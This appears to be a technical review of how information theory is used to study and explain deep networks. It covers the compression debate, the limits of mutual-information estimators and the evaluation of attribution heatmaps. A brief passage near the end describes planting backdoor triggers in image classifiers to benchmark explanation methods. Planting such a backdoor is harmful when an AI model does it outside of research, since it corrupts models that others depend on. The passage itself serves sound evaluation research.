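A long dispute about how networks learn shows how easily an effect of the choice of bins can be mistaken for a property of the network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and estimated the information between the input and each layer during training. The estimates first rose, then fell for most of the training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They attributed it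 to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and saw the same fall in information. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins, the information in the ReLU layers only rose. The results differ because tanh is bounded, while ReLU has no upper limit. A single tanh neuron with small weights is nearly linear, so increasing the weights spreads its outputs over more bins. When the weights are very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls in one of the two outermost bins, so the binned output carries about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's positive outputs keep spreading as the weights grow.

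They then kept the tanh network and changed only the bins, making them narrower near −1 and 1. The compression disappeared from most layers. When the bins were as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, which is the entropy of 4,096 equally likely patterns. The fall in the original plots therefore can't be a loss of information from the real activations.

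Experiments also contradicted the claims that compression is caused by the randomness of training on sampled batches and that it helps networks generalise. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, produced similar compression. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

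Saxe and colleagues' main point concerns the assumed bins or noise, not the accuracy of the estimate. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes a response that misses this point and accuses them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. In their linear networks, they calculated the information exactly for a given noise level. They also got similar results for tanh and ReLU with two other estimators.

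However, the explanation in terms of tanh was too simple. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with three activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends. ReLU networks compressed from only some random starting points, and their average over 50 starts showed no clear phases. A later thesis by one of the original authors, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed on MNIST only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

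Goldfeld and colleagues made the question well defined by adding noise to the network itself, both during and after training. On MNIST, the network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. In these noisy networks, the information is finite and depends on the weights, and it sometimes fell during training.

The fall happened when activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measure in the earlier studies tracks the same clustering. So the original plots showed a real change in the geometry of the activations, but not a loss of information. When a constraint on the weights prevented tight clusters, the compression vanished and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

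Even with real noise, the amount of noise can determine whether the information rises or falls. As a single tanh neuron trained on four inputs, its outputs for the three inputs in one class moved closer together, while its output for the fourth, in the other class, moved away. With little noise, the information fell as the three outputs merged. With more noise, those three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose as the two classes separated.

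In one experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. During training, the hidden layer's information about the whole input did not fall, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Measuring only the layer's total information can therefore miss which inputs the network is learning to ignore.

### Too many cells for the data

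Binning works well when there are few bins. Amjad and colleagues scored single hidden neurons against ten classes and found that using more than two bins per neuron made no significant difference. Two bins and ten classes make a table of 20 cells, which thousands of images fill easily.

Chance patterns in a sample make histogram estimates of the information too high. For independent variables with r and c bins and N examples, the average error is about (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N) nats. With 10,000 images, the error is less than 0.001 bits for one two-bin neuron and ten classes. For eight such neurons together, which have 256 possible combinations of bins, it is about 0.17 bits.

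With hundreds of neurons or pixels, the histogram method fails. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in the hidden layers of an MNIST network, and nearly all of the 10,000 images still produced a unique pattern. If every pattern occurs only once, the pattern appears to determine the label. With ten equally common classes, the histogram estimate is then 3.32 bits of information about the label, even if the labels are shuffled at random.

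Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by inferring how densely the data lie from the distance between each example and its neighbours. This assumes that the density hardly changes over that distance. With 784 independent, uniformly distributed pixels and 10,000 images, a box that contains one image on average has to cover 98.8% of the range of every pixel, so even the nearest neighbour is too far away for this assumption to be safe. The problem is less extreme for real images because their pixels are correlated. But *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) cites a proof that the standard nearest-neighbour estimator can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the true information.

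Adding known noise smooths the distribution, which makes estimation easier but doesn't remove the problem. The error bound for Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size but grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one of their small networks, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples, though in practice the estimate stopped changing at 4 million.

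### Training a network to estimate the information

Neural estimators avoid estimating the full distribution. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a network f to give a high score to real pairs (x, y) and a low score to pairs that combine an x and a y at random. It uses an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan,

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[f(x,y)] − ln E_shuffled[e^f(x,y)],

with the result in nats. The two sides are equal when f is the pointwise information, ln [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], or differs from it only by a constant. Any other f gives a lower value.

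The exponential in the second term makes the bound hard to estimate from samples. Suppose f is 20 for every real pair and for one in a million shuffled pairs, and zero for the rest. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the rare pairs dominate the second average and bring the bound down to 13.8 nats. A sample of 50,000 shuffled pairs has a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is 20 nats.

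InfoNCE, the objective behind contrastive predictive coding (CPC), is more stable. It presents one y with k candidates for x, of which one is the real partner, and trains f to pick it out:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[ ln ( e^f(x,y) / ((1/k) Σ_j e^f(x_j,y)) ) ].

The numerator is one of the k terms in the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed k and the estimate cannot exceed ln k. With 128 candidates, the estimate is at most 4.85 nats, however much information the variables share.

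McAllester and Stratos prove that a better design can't remove this kind of ceiling. If a method turns N samples into a lower bound on the information, and that bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with a probability of at least 96% the bound is no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 26.6 nats for 50,000 samples. If the method knows the joint distribution exactly but has to learn about the shuffled pairs from samples, a related theorem lowers the limit to ln N, or 10.8 nats.

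The proof of the tighter limit changes the source of the shuffled pairs so that each draw has a 1/N chance of being a real pair. After this change, the quantity the method bounds is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of all samples of size N from the changed source contain none of these real pairs, and they look exactly like samples from the original source. A method that has to be right for both sources therefore can't reliably give a bound above ln N for either. This result contradicts a claim in the MINE paper that far fewer samples are enough, and McAllester and Stratos identify an error in the proof of that claim.

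The theorem still allows estimates that are accurate but not guaranteed to be. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that trains two ordinary predictive models, one for X alone and one for X given Y, and subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. They tested it on normally distributed data with 128 pairs per training step. All figures are in nats.

| True information | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | CPC | Difference of losses |
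|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The excellent results in the last column come from an easy test. The predictive models used normal distributions, which are the correct form for these data, although a slightly wrong form did about as well. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every estimator to get as close as possible to the true value, which nobody knows for a real network.

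On real text, the estimated mutual information was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly matched pairs. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second estimate was off by at least 2.4 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but large compared with an attribution score for a ten-class output, which can't exceed 3.3 bits.

### When the logarithmic limit matters

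When Y is a class, I(X;Y) is small enough to estimate despite the limit. It is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 nats for 1,000 classes, both below even the tighter limit of 10.8 nats for 50,000 samples. The difficulty in this case is training a good enough predictor.

The number of samples required matters much more for I(X;S), the information that a source signal or another internal signal carries about the photograph. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that, in general, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the amount of information.

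For the winning class among 1,000, Deng and colleagues' minimality condition requires I(X;S) to be at most 9.97 bits. With 50,000 photographs, the limits of 10.8 and 26.6 nats correspond to 15.6 and 38.4 bits. Both exceed 9.97 bits, so the theorems don't rule out showing that a source signal breaks the condition. But they do rule out a guarantee that I(X;S) is at least 50 bits, so it could be impossible to tell a modest violation from an enormous one.

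### What a bound can establish

A lower bound of 0.4 bits shows that an input carries at least that much information, whereas an upper bound of 0.01 bits shows that it carries almost none. A small lower bound is inconclusive because the predictor may simply have been weak, as can happen with L2X. A large upper bound is also inconclusive, since the method may have counted the same information many times, as IBA does with correlated features.

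For the winning class of a deterministic network, ordinary predictive models can provide a lower bound on an input's marginal score and an upper bound on its conditional score. Suppose H(Y) is 1 bit, and a model that sees only one column of a table predicts the network's class with an average loss of 0.6 bits. The column's marginal score is then at least 0.4 bits. Suppose another model sees every column except this one and has an average loss of 0.05 bits. Because the full table determines the class, the missing column's conditional score equals H(Y|X_rest), which is at most 0.05 bits.

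A modest sample is enough to measure these losses. If a model never gives any class a probability below 0.001, then 50,000 new examples give an estimate of its average loss to within about 0.05 nats with 99% confidence, according to a bound in McAllester and Stratos.

Together, the two models show that the column carries information about the output, but that the other columns also supply almost all of that information. The models don't show which column the network uses, as with the centimetres and inches in the clothing-size network.

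Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the difference. Suppose a column exactly duplicates another, so its true conditional score is zero. A model trained on the full table gives a lower bound of 0.95 bits of information about the output, and a model trained without the duplicate gives 0.85 bits because its training went slightly worse. The column's estimated score is then 0.1 bits, entirely because of the difference in training. Such differences could also give a score of zero to a column that matters. Methods that retrain a model without each input can make this error.

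Subtracting a lower bound on I(X_rest;Y) from an upper bound on I(X;Y) gives an upper bound on the input's conditional score. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives a lower bound on the score. But the gaps in the two bounds add up, so the result is often too loose to be useful.

### What replaces an unknown input

Any score based on p(y|x_S), the prediction from only some of the inputs, requires a rule for what the network receives in place of the others. Covert and colleagues list the rules that 26 explanation methods use. Some methods insert zeros or default values, some blur the image, some draw replacement values at random, and others train separate models on the remaining inputs.

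The AND network shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose its two pixels are now correlated, so that each is still white half the time but they match in 90% of images. In one image, both pixels are white and the output is "bright". For this image, the table shows the probability of "bright" when only A is known, and the information B then adds.

| What replaces pixel B | Probability of "bright" | Information that B adds, in bits |
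|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | Infinite |
| White | 1 | 0 |
| A random value of B from any image | 0.5 | 1 |
| A random value of B from images in which A is white | 0.9 | 0.152 |

When the replacement is a fixed value, the score measures how the network responds to one particular altered image. This can be useful if the replacement means something, such as an empty field on a form. But in this example black is no more neutral than white, and the two lead to opposite conclusions.

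Independent resampling, in the third row, measures how the network responds to B when nothing links the two pixels. It suits the engineer because an input the network never reads always gets a score of zero. However, the two pixels differ in half of the resampled images, compared with 10% of the real ones, so the score depends heavily on how the network behaves on images that were rare or absent in training.

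Conditional resampling, in the last row, shows what an observer who knows A can infer about the output. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability, and only this rule makes the score equal to the pointwise information from the second section. But it can give a positive score to an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network copies A and does not use B. In the same image, B alone raises the probability of a white output from 0.5 to 0.9, so conditional resampling gives B 0.848 bits, while independent resampling gives it zero.

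These two rules give different results because they measure different things, so more data would not remove the difference. Sengupta and colleagues make the same point about the versions of SHAP, which can score correlated inputs differently without any version being wrong. Researchers should therefore report the removal rule with each published score, just as they should report the bins with a binned information value.

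Conditional resampling is also the hardest to carry out, since it requires a model of how each missing pixel depends on all the visible ones. Errors in that model directly affect the score. If the model estimated that the pixels match in 80% of images instead of 90%, B's score in the table would rise from 0.152 to 0.322 bits. REAL-X avoids the need for such a model by training a predictor on random subsets of the inputs, but that predictor also makes errors. Sengupta and colleagues condition on only a small group of related inputs, because estimates of conditional information become less reliable as the number of known inputs grows.

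The choice of replacement value also matters for hidden neurons. When Amjad and colleagues disabled neurons by setting their outputs to zero, the network's performance occasionally dropped slightly more than when they replaced each neuron's output with its average.

### Information that a given predictor can use

Xu and others (2020) proposed a different quantity in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Instead of asking how much information X holds about Y in principle, they ask how much of it a chosen family of predictors, V, can use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest loss without X. The usable information is

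I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information. Usable information is never negative, because V must allow a predictor to ignore X.

For example, the two inputs of XOR, A and B, together hold 1 bit about the output. But if V contains only logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability, the usable information is zero, because the best of them predicts XOR no better than guessing. If an earlier layer also supplies the product AB, the weighted sum A + B − 2AB equals the output, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

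The rise doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies to ordinary mutual information. The layer put existing information into a form the predictor could use, without creating any. This is arguably a better description of what a deep network's layers do, since a measure that gives every layer 12 bits before and after training can't show that the network has learned anything.

Usable information can also be finite for a logit. For example, suppose the predictors output a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean that depends linearly on x. If y = x and both have variance 1, the usable information is 1/(2σ²) nats, which is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 and 50 nats for σ = 0.1. The choice of σ affects the result as strongly as the bin width did, but σ is part of the definition of usable information here.

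Usable information lacks several useful properties of mutual information. It isn't symmetric, since predicting Y from X can be easier than predicting X from Y. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way leaves mutual information unchanged but can change usable information, because convolutional predictors depend on neighbouring pixels. Bits from two studies are comparable only if both used the same family of predictors.

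Xu and others prove that, for suitably limited families of predictors, the estimate of usable information approaches the true value as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how flexible the family is. If training finds a predictor close to the best in the family, its held-out loss estimates usable information directly, instead of giving a lower bound of unknown quality on a different quantity.

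For attribution, the choice of predictor family determines what a score of zero means. With logistic regressions, both inputs of XOR would score zero even when revealed together, although a network that computes XOR depends on both. The family should therefore be able to compute at least what the network computes. If it contains the network, the usable information in the full input equals the ordinary I(X;Y) when Y is the predicted class or a label drawn from the softmax. Scores for subsets of the input could still be wrong, because the best predictor from half of a photograph may be quite different from the network, which takes the whole photograph as input.

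## Tests of the scores and what they show

Nobody has a correct heatmap for ResNet-50, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Most of the evidence about IBA, InputIBA and MIP-IN comes from five tests:

| Test | Procedure | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Count how many of the top-ranked pixels lie inside a box around the object | The heatmap highlights the object |
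| Removal | Replace high- or low-ranked regions and record the change in the output | The network needs the high-ranked regions and can do without the low-ranked ones |
| Sensitivity-n | Blank out n random pixels many times and correlate the change in the logit with their summed scores | Scores are proportional to effects |
| Retraining after removal | Remove the top-ranked pixels from every image and train a new network on the rest | The removed pixels held information about the label that the rest lacks |
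| Weight randomisation | Replace trained weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again | The heatmap depends on what the network has learned |

### Finding the object

ImageNet includes boxes that mark where the objects are. For a box of n pixels, Schulz and colleagues took the n highest-scored pixels in the photograph and measured what share fell inside the box. They used 11,849 validation photographs in which the boxes cover less than a third of the image. A random heatmap scores 0.167, the average share of the photograph that the boxes cover.

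| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| IBA (β = 10/k) | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| LRP, better of two versions | not tested | 0.441 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |

Guided Backpropagation passes gradients backwards but drops negative values at every ReLU unit. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, and GuidedGrad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. IBA beat the best of these methods by 0.152 on both networks.

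Deng and colleagues tested MIP-IN with the same measure on just over 5,000 photographs. MIP-IN scored 0.648 on VGG19 and 0.662 on ResNet-50, while SmoothGrad, the best of the other methods, scored 0.518 and 0.541. They did not test IBA, and their results are not comparable with those of Schulz and colleagues. SmoothGrad's ResNet-50 score was 0.102 higher in Deng and colleagues' test, a difference more than twice the gap between MIP-IN and IBA. Deng and colleagues also trained MIP-IN's inverse layers, without using the boxes, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which included the test photographs. The other methods had no such training.

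Zhang and colleagues objected that this measure depends only on the ranking of pixels and doesn't reflect how the scores are spread outside the box. They repeated the measurement at many cut-offs, each time dividing the total score inside the box by the number of pixels above the cut-off. On 1,000 photographs with VGG-16, InputIBA scored 0.476 and Guided Backpropagation tied for second place at 0.421. IBA scored 0.356, which they attribute to its coarser heatmaps.

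These results show that the heatmaps outline objects well, but they can't confirm that the scores measure information, because a network may use the background. If a network recognises locomotives by their tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and gets a low localisation score. A program that outlines the most prominent object in every photograph would get a high score without using the network.

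### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and others (2018) proposed a test that would expose such a program. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Randomising the last layer already ruins the network's decisions, so a heatmap that explains those decisions should change.

Deng and colleagues list six methods that fail the test: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, one common form of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and PatternAttribution. All six change the rules for passing an ordinary gradient backwards through the network.

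IBA and InputIBA did better. Schulz and colleagues compared heatmaps from before and after randomisation using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Randomising the final layer lowered the average similarity for IBA by about 0.4. The drop was larger for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, while the heatmaps of Guided Backpropagation and LRP stayed similar even when much of the network was randomised. Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA on 1,000 photographs and found that the similarity fell quickly towards zero.

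Nie and others (2018) explained some of the failures by showing that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet partly reconstruct the photograph. Sixt and others (2020) explained those of LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition by showing that repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries makes different starting vectors point in nearly the same direction. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13), and turns (0, 1) into (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three layers, it hardly matters which vector came in at the top, so the choice of class and the weights of the last layer have almost no effect on the heatmap.

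In 2025, Zheng and colleagues gave a single explanation for why Guided Backpropagation, LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and RectGrad return approximately the input even when a network's weights are random. These methods drop the terms that point away from the input. In deeper networks, the effect builds up from layer to layer. The more closely the backward signal resembles a layer's activations, the more closely the signal passed to the layer below resembles the layer's input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Random vectors with many entries nearly meet these conditions. The trained weights of VGG-16 meet them less well, and its heatmaps resembled the input less closely.

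They tested this theory against the older ones. Nie and others had assumed normally distributed weights, while the new theory requires only that the weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Weights drawn evenly from a ring meet this requirement without being normally distributed, and they reproduced the photograph about as well as normal weights did. Weights drawn evenly from a square, which are more likely to point in some directions than others, did much worse.

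The theory of Sixt and others implies that no change to the top layers should affect the heatmap. But when Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, much of the heatmap's content disappeared. This supports Zheng and colleagues' view that the methods are insensitive to randomisation in particular, because randomisation leaves enough weight vectors pointing in all directions.

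Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a method, since one that returned random noise would pass too. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Binder and others showing that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the neurons that contributed most before randomisation may still do so afterwards. However, when Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the weakest 10% of active neurons in the upper layers, they got the same heatmaps as from the strongest 10%.

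Deng and colleagues' main experiments on MIP-IN do not include weight randomisation. The test would be useful because MIP-IN shares its signal directions with the PatternNet family, and PatternAttribution is among the methods that fail it. It would also take more work than usual, because MIP-IN's inverse layers would have to be retrained for every randomised network. Schulz and colleagues left PatternAttribution out of their own test for a similar reason, since they would have had to re-estimate its signal directions each time.

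Deng and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps depend on the class being explained. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed VGG19 heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two heatmaps. The distances were much larger for MIP-IN, gradients, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP than for Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, MIP-IN's heatmaps for the dog's breed and for the cat each covered only the corresponding animal.

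This rules out the simplest failure, in which a method produces the same heatmap for every class. But a large distance can be misleading. Deep Taylor Decomposition also had a fairly large average distance, yet when Deng and colleagues looked at individual photographs, they found that either its two heatmaps were almost identical or one was blank. A difference between the heatmaps also doesn't show that either is right.

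Their other check used a small network without convolutions or pooling, which they trained on MNIST. Convolution and pooling can produce tidy heatmaps by themselves, so they tested which methods still gave readable ones without them. MIP-IN's were the cleanest. This makes it less likely that MIP-IN's heatmaps look good because of the network's architecture, but the test still judges heatmaps by how they look to a person.

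### Removing what the heatmap ranks

Removal tests directly measure how removing parts of the input affects the network. Schulz and colleagues divided each photograph into square tiles and ranked the tiles by their total score. They then replaced the tiles one by one with a constant colour, once starting from the highest-ranked and once from the lowest-ranked. A good ranking makes the class probability fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they scored each ranking by the area between the two curves.

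The second curve is the more direct test of IBA's guarantee. If regions with almost no bits are unnecessary, the network should still recognise the object after they are removed. The first curve is harder to interpret because small changes to an image can disrupt a network even if the changed region contained nothing meaningful.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles |
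|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |

IBA's lead over GuidedGrad-CAM is much smaller on this test than in localisation, and it disappears for large tiles on ResNet-50. Schulz and colleagues also chose IBA's settings by searching for the best results on this test, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. The localisation results are therefore the fairer comparison, even though we learn less about the network from them.

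Guided Backpropagation beats Integrated Gradients in every column, although it fails the weight randomisation test, which Integrated Gradients passes. Zheng and colleagues explain that the pixels Guided Backpropagation ranks highly feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts almost any decision. A heatmap can therefore get a good removal score even if it has little to do with the particular class.

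Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, removing or restoring individual pixels, and InputIBA had the best results. It also did well on film reviews, where they replaced words with a token for unknown words.

Sensitivity-n uses random sets of pixels, so it doesn't depend on a ranking. Schulz and colleagues drew 100 random sets of each size for 1,000 photographs. With single pixels, the correlations for all methods were below 0.1, too low to separate them. With 8 by 8 tiles, they rose to about 0.3, and IBA did best on sets of more than about 2,000 pixels. On small sets, a method that blanks out each tile and records the drop in the logit did best, as expected, because the test performs the same operation. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the test, InputIBA did best on sets of more than 100 pixels.

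A high correlation requires the effects of different pixels to be additive, but information often isn't. Suppose a logit is 5 if at least one of two dogs is visible and 0 otherwise. Blanking out one dog alone changes nothing, but blanking out both lowers the logit by 5. No pair of scores can match all three results, so even a perfect account of the redundant information would do poorly here.

All these tests give the network altered images unlike those it was trained on, a problem that retraining avoids. Zhang and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained a new network on what was left. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, but with IBA and InputIBA it fell much earlier. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches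 for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction, did slightly better still. Smoothing InputIBA's heatmaps removed the difference, so it was probably due to smoothness.

A new network can use evidence that the original one ignored, however, so retraining measures the information left in the data rather than what the original network uses. For example, if a photograph contains both a locomotive and its tracks, removing the tracks may leave the new network's accuracy intact even if the original network relied only on the tracks.

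### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining also has a flaw, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) described in terms of mutual information in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, a dataset might have two equally common classes of photograph, with an object on the left in one and on the right in the other. A perfect heatmap marks the object, and the test paints those pixels black. The new network is then trained on images without the object, but it can still infer the class from the position of the black patch. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the perfect heatmap gets the worst possible result.

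Let M be the mask that shows which pixels were removed, x′ the image after removal, and L the true label. Then

I(x′;L) = I(x′;L|M) + I(M;L) − I(M;L|x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. In the left-and-right example, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit. The black patch makes the mask fully visible in x′, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit.

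If the fill completely hid where the gap had been, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, which is correct. Rong and colleagues therefore fill removed pixels by interpolation with added noise, which makes the mask hard to infer. This can't always hide the mask entirely, because if the remaining pixels and the mask both depend on the class, each carries information about the other.

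The leak is the same problem as encoding in trained selectors, but it distorts the test instead of the explanation. Rong and colleagues found that it was significant for popular methods on real images. It also helped explain why tests contradict each other. Integrated Gradients and two smoothed versions of it changed places in the ranking depending on whether the test removed the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels first. With the new way of filling gaps, the rankings became much more consistent, and skipping the retraining hardly changed them. The group's test, ROAD, therefore omits retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

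This casts some doubt on the retraining results for CIFAR-10. When accuracy stays high after 70% of the pixels are removed, the heatmap may have picked unimportant pixels, or the pattern of removed pixels may have revealed the class.

### A ranking built for the test

Insertion and deletion are the most common removal tests. Insertion starts from a blurred photograph and restores pixels from the highest-ranked down, while deletion starts from the original and blanks them out in the same order. The area under the insertion curve is the class probability averaged over every number of restored pixels. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a method can optimise this area directly.

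Ra-NEM trains a network to score the pixels of any photograph. For each training image, the method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scored pixels, replaces the rest and measures the probability the original network gives to the class it predicted for the full image. Averaged over many values of k, this probability approximates the area under the curve of probability against the number of pixels kept. As in L2X, Gumbel noise and a smooth approximation of the selection allow training by gradient descent.

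A single ranking can be best for every k only if the best set of k pixels always lies inside the best set of k + 1. Suppose the class probability is 0.6 with only region A visible, 0.5 with only B or only C, 0.7 with A and one other, and 0.95 with B and C together. A is the best single region, but B and C are the best pair. Ranking B and C first gives the highest area, even though it puts A last. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many networks, and argue that any method that produces one heatmap per image makes the same assumption.

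They tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. The table shows five of the nine, including IBA. RISE averages the network's responses to thousands of random masks, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | ViT (transformer) |
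|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |

IBA came third on ResNet-50, second on VGG-16 and joint fifth on ConvNeXt. Its average score over these three networks was 0.455, behind Ra-NEM at 0.490 and just ahead of RISE at 0.451. This is a strong result for a method from 2020, though IBA had a clear lead in the original tests, which did not include RISE. IBA took 0.24 seconds per photograph, compared with about 13 for RISE.

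Møller and colleagues also randomised the networks' weights for 100 photographs and correlated the rankings before and after. A correlation near zero is ideal. IBA's was −0.07 on ResNet-50 but about −0.30 on the other two networks, where the new ranking was partly a reversal of the old one. The heatmaps clearly changed, which is mainly what the test checks for, but something in them did not depend on the trained weights.

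Ra-NEM's first place should be treated with some caution because the method was trained on the quantity that the test measures. Ra-NEM also did well on a related measure, the smallest share of pixels whose removal changes the predicted class. On ResNet-50 that share was 16.8%, compared with 24.2% for RISE. But this is also a removal test, so it doesn't independently confirm the first result.

### Transformers and planted evidence

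Møller and colleagues left IBA out of the ViT comparison because they found no version of it for image transformers, although Hong and colleagues' CoIBA is one. The omission matters because results on convolutional networks are a poor guide to transformers. For example, Integrated Gradients ranked near the bottom of the nine methods on VGG-16 but second on ViT.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found the same on a larger scale. They compared 13 methods on eight networks, ranging from ordinary convolutional networks to several kinds of transformer, and concluded that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over. None of the 13 is a bottleneck method, but the results suggest that IBA's success on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 is weak evidence of how a bottleneck would perform on a transformer.

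Nishankar and colleagues' findings also weaken the evidence from bounding boxes. When they scored localisation with boxes, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best on convolutional networks and most transformers. When they used pixel-level masks of the object instead, they found that much of this advantage came from saturation of the box measure, not from accurate localisation. Their box measure differs from the one Schulz and colleagues used, so the finding doesn't directly overturn IBA's 0.620. But a box around a dog also contains grass, and a coarse blob in the middle of the box can score well under either measure.

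A more decisive test would use a network whose reasons for a prediction are known in advance. One way to create such a network is to plant a *backdoor* by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labeling them all as one target class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever an image contains the trigger, and a correct heatmap for that prediction should highlight the trigger.

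*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) builds a test on this idea and argues that the test largely avoids the leak through the mask. The test replaces the highlighted pixels with pixels from the clean version of the image. The clean pixels contain no extra information about the target class, so the mask's shape should reveal almost nothing about that class.

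Attribution results can depend on the kind of trigger planted. Zheng and colleagues fed Guided Backpropagation heatmaps of CIFAR-10 images back into networks with four kinds of backdoor. The heatmap alone reproduced the original decision for BadNet and Dynamic, but the decision changed considerably for InputAware and WaNet. Most evaluations have used BadNet or similar backdoors, so a method that finds those triggers may not find other kinds. None of the experiments described above tests IBA, InputIBA or MIP-IN on a planted trigger.

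### Rankings or bits

None of these tests checks whether the number of bits is right. Multiplying every score in a heatmap by ten keeps the pixels in the same order, so the results of the standard localisation test and the removal tests do not change. Sensitivity-n does not change either, because a correlation does not depend on scale. Ra-NEM had the best average result, even though Møller and colleagues say that only the order of its scores has meaning.

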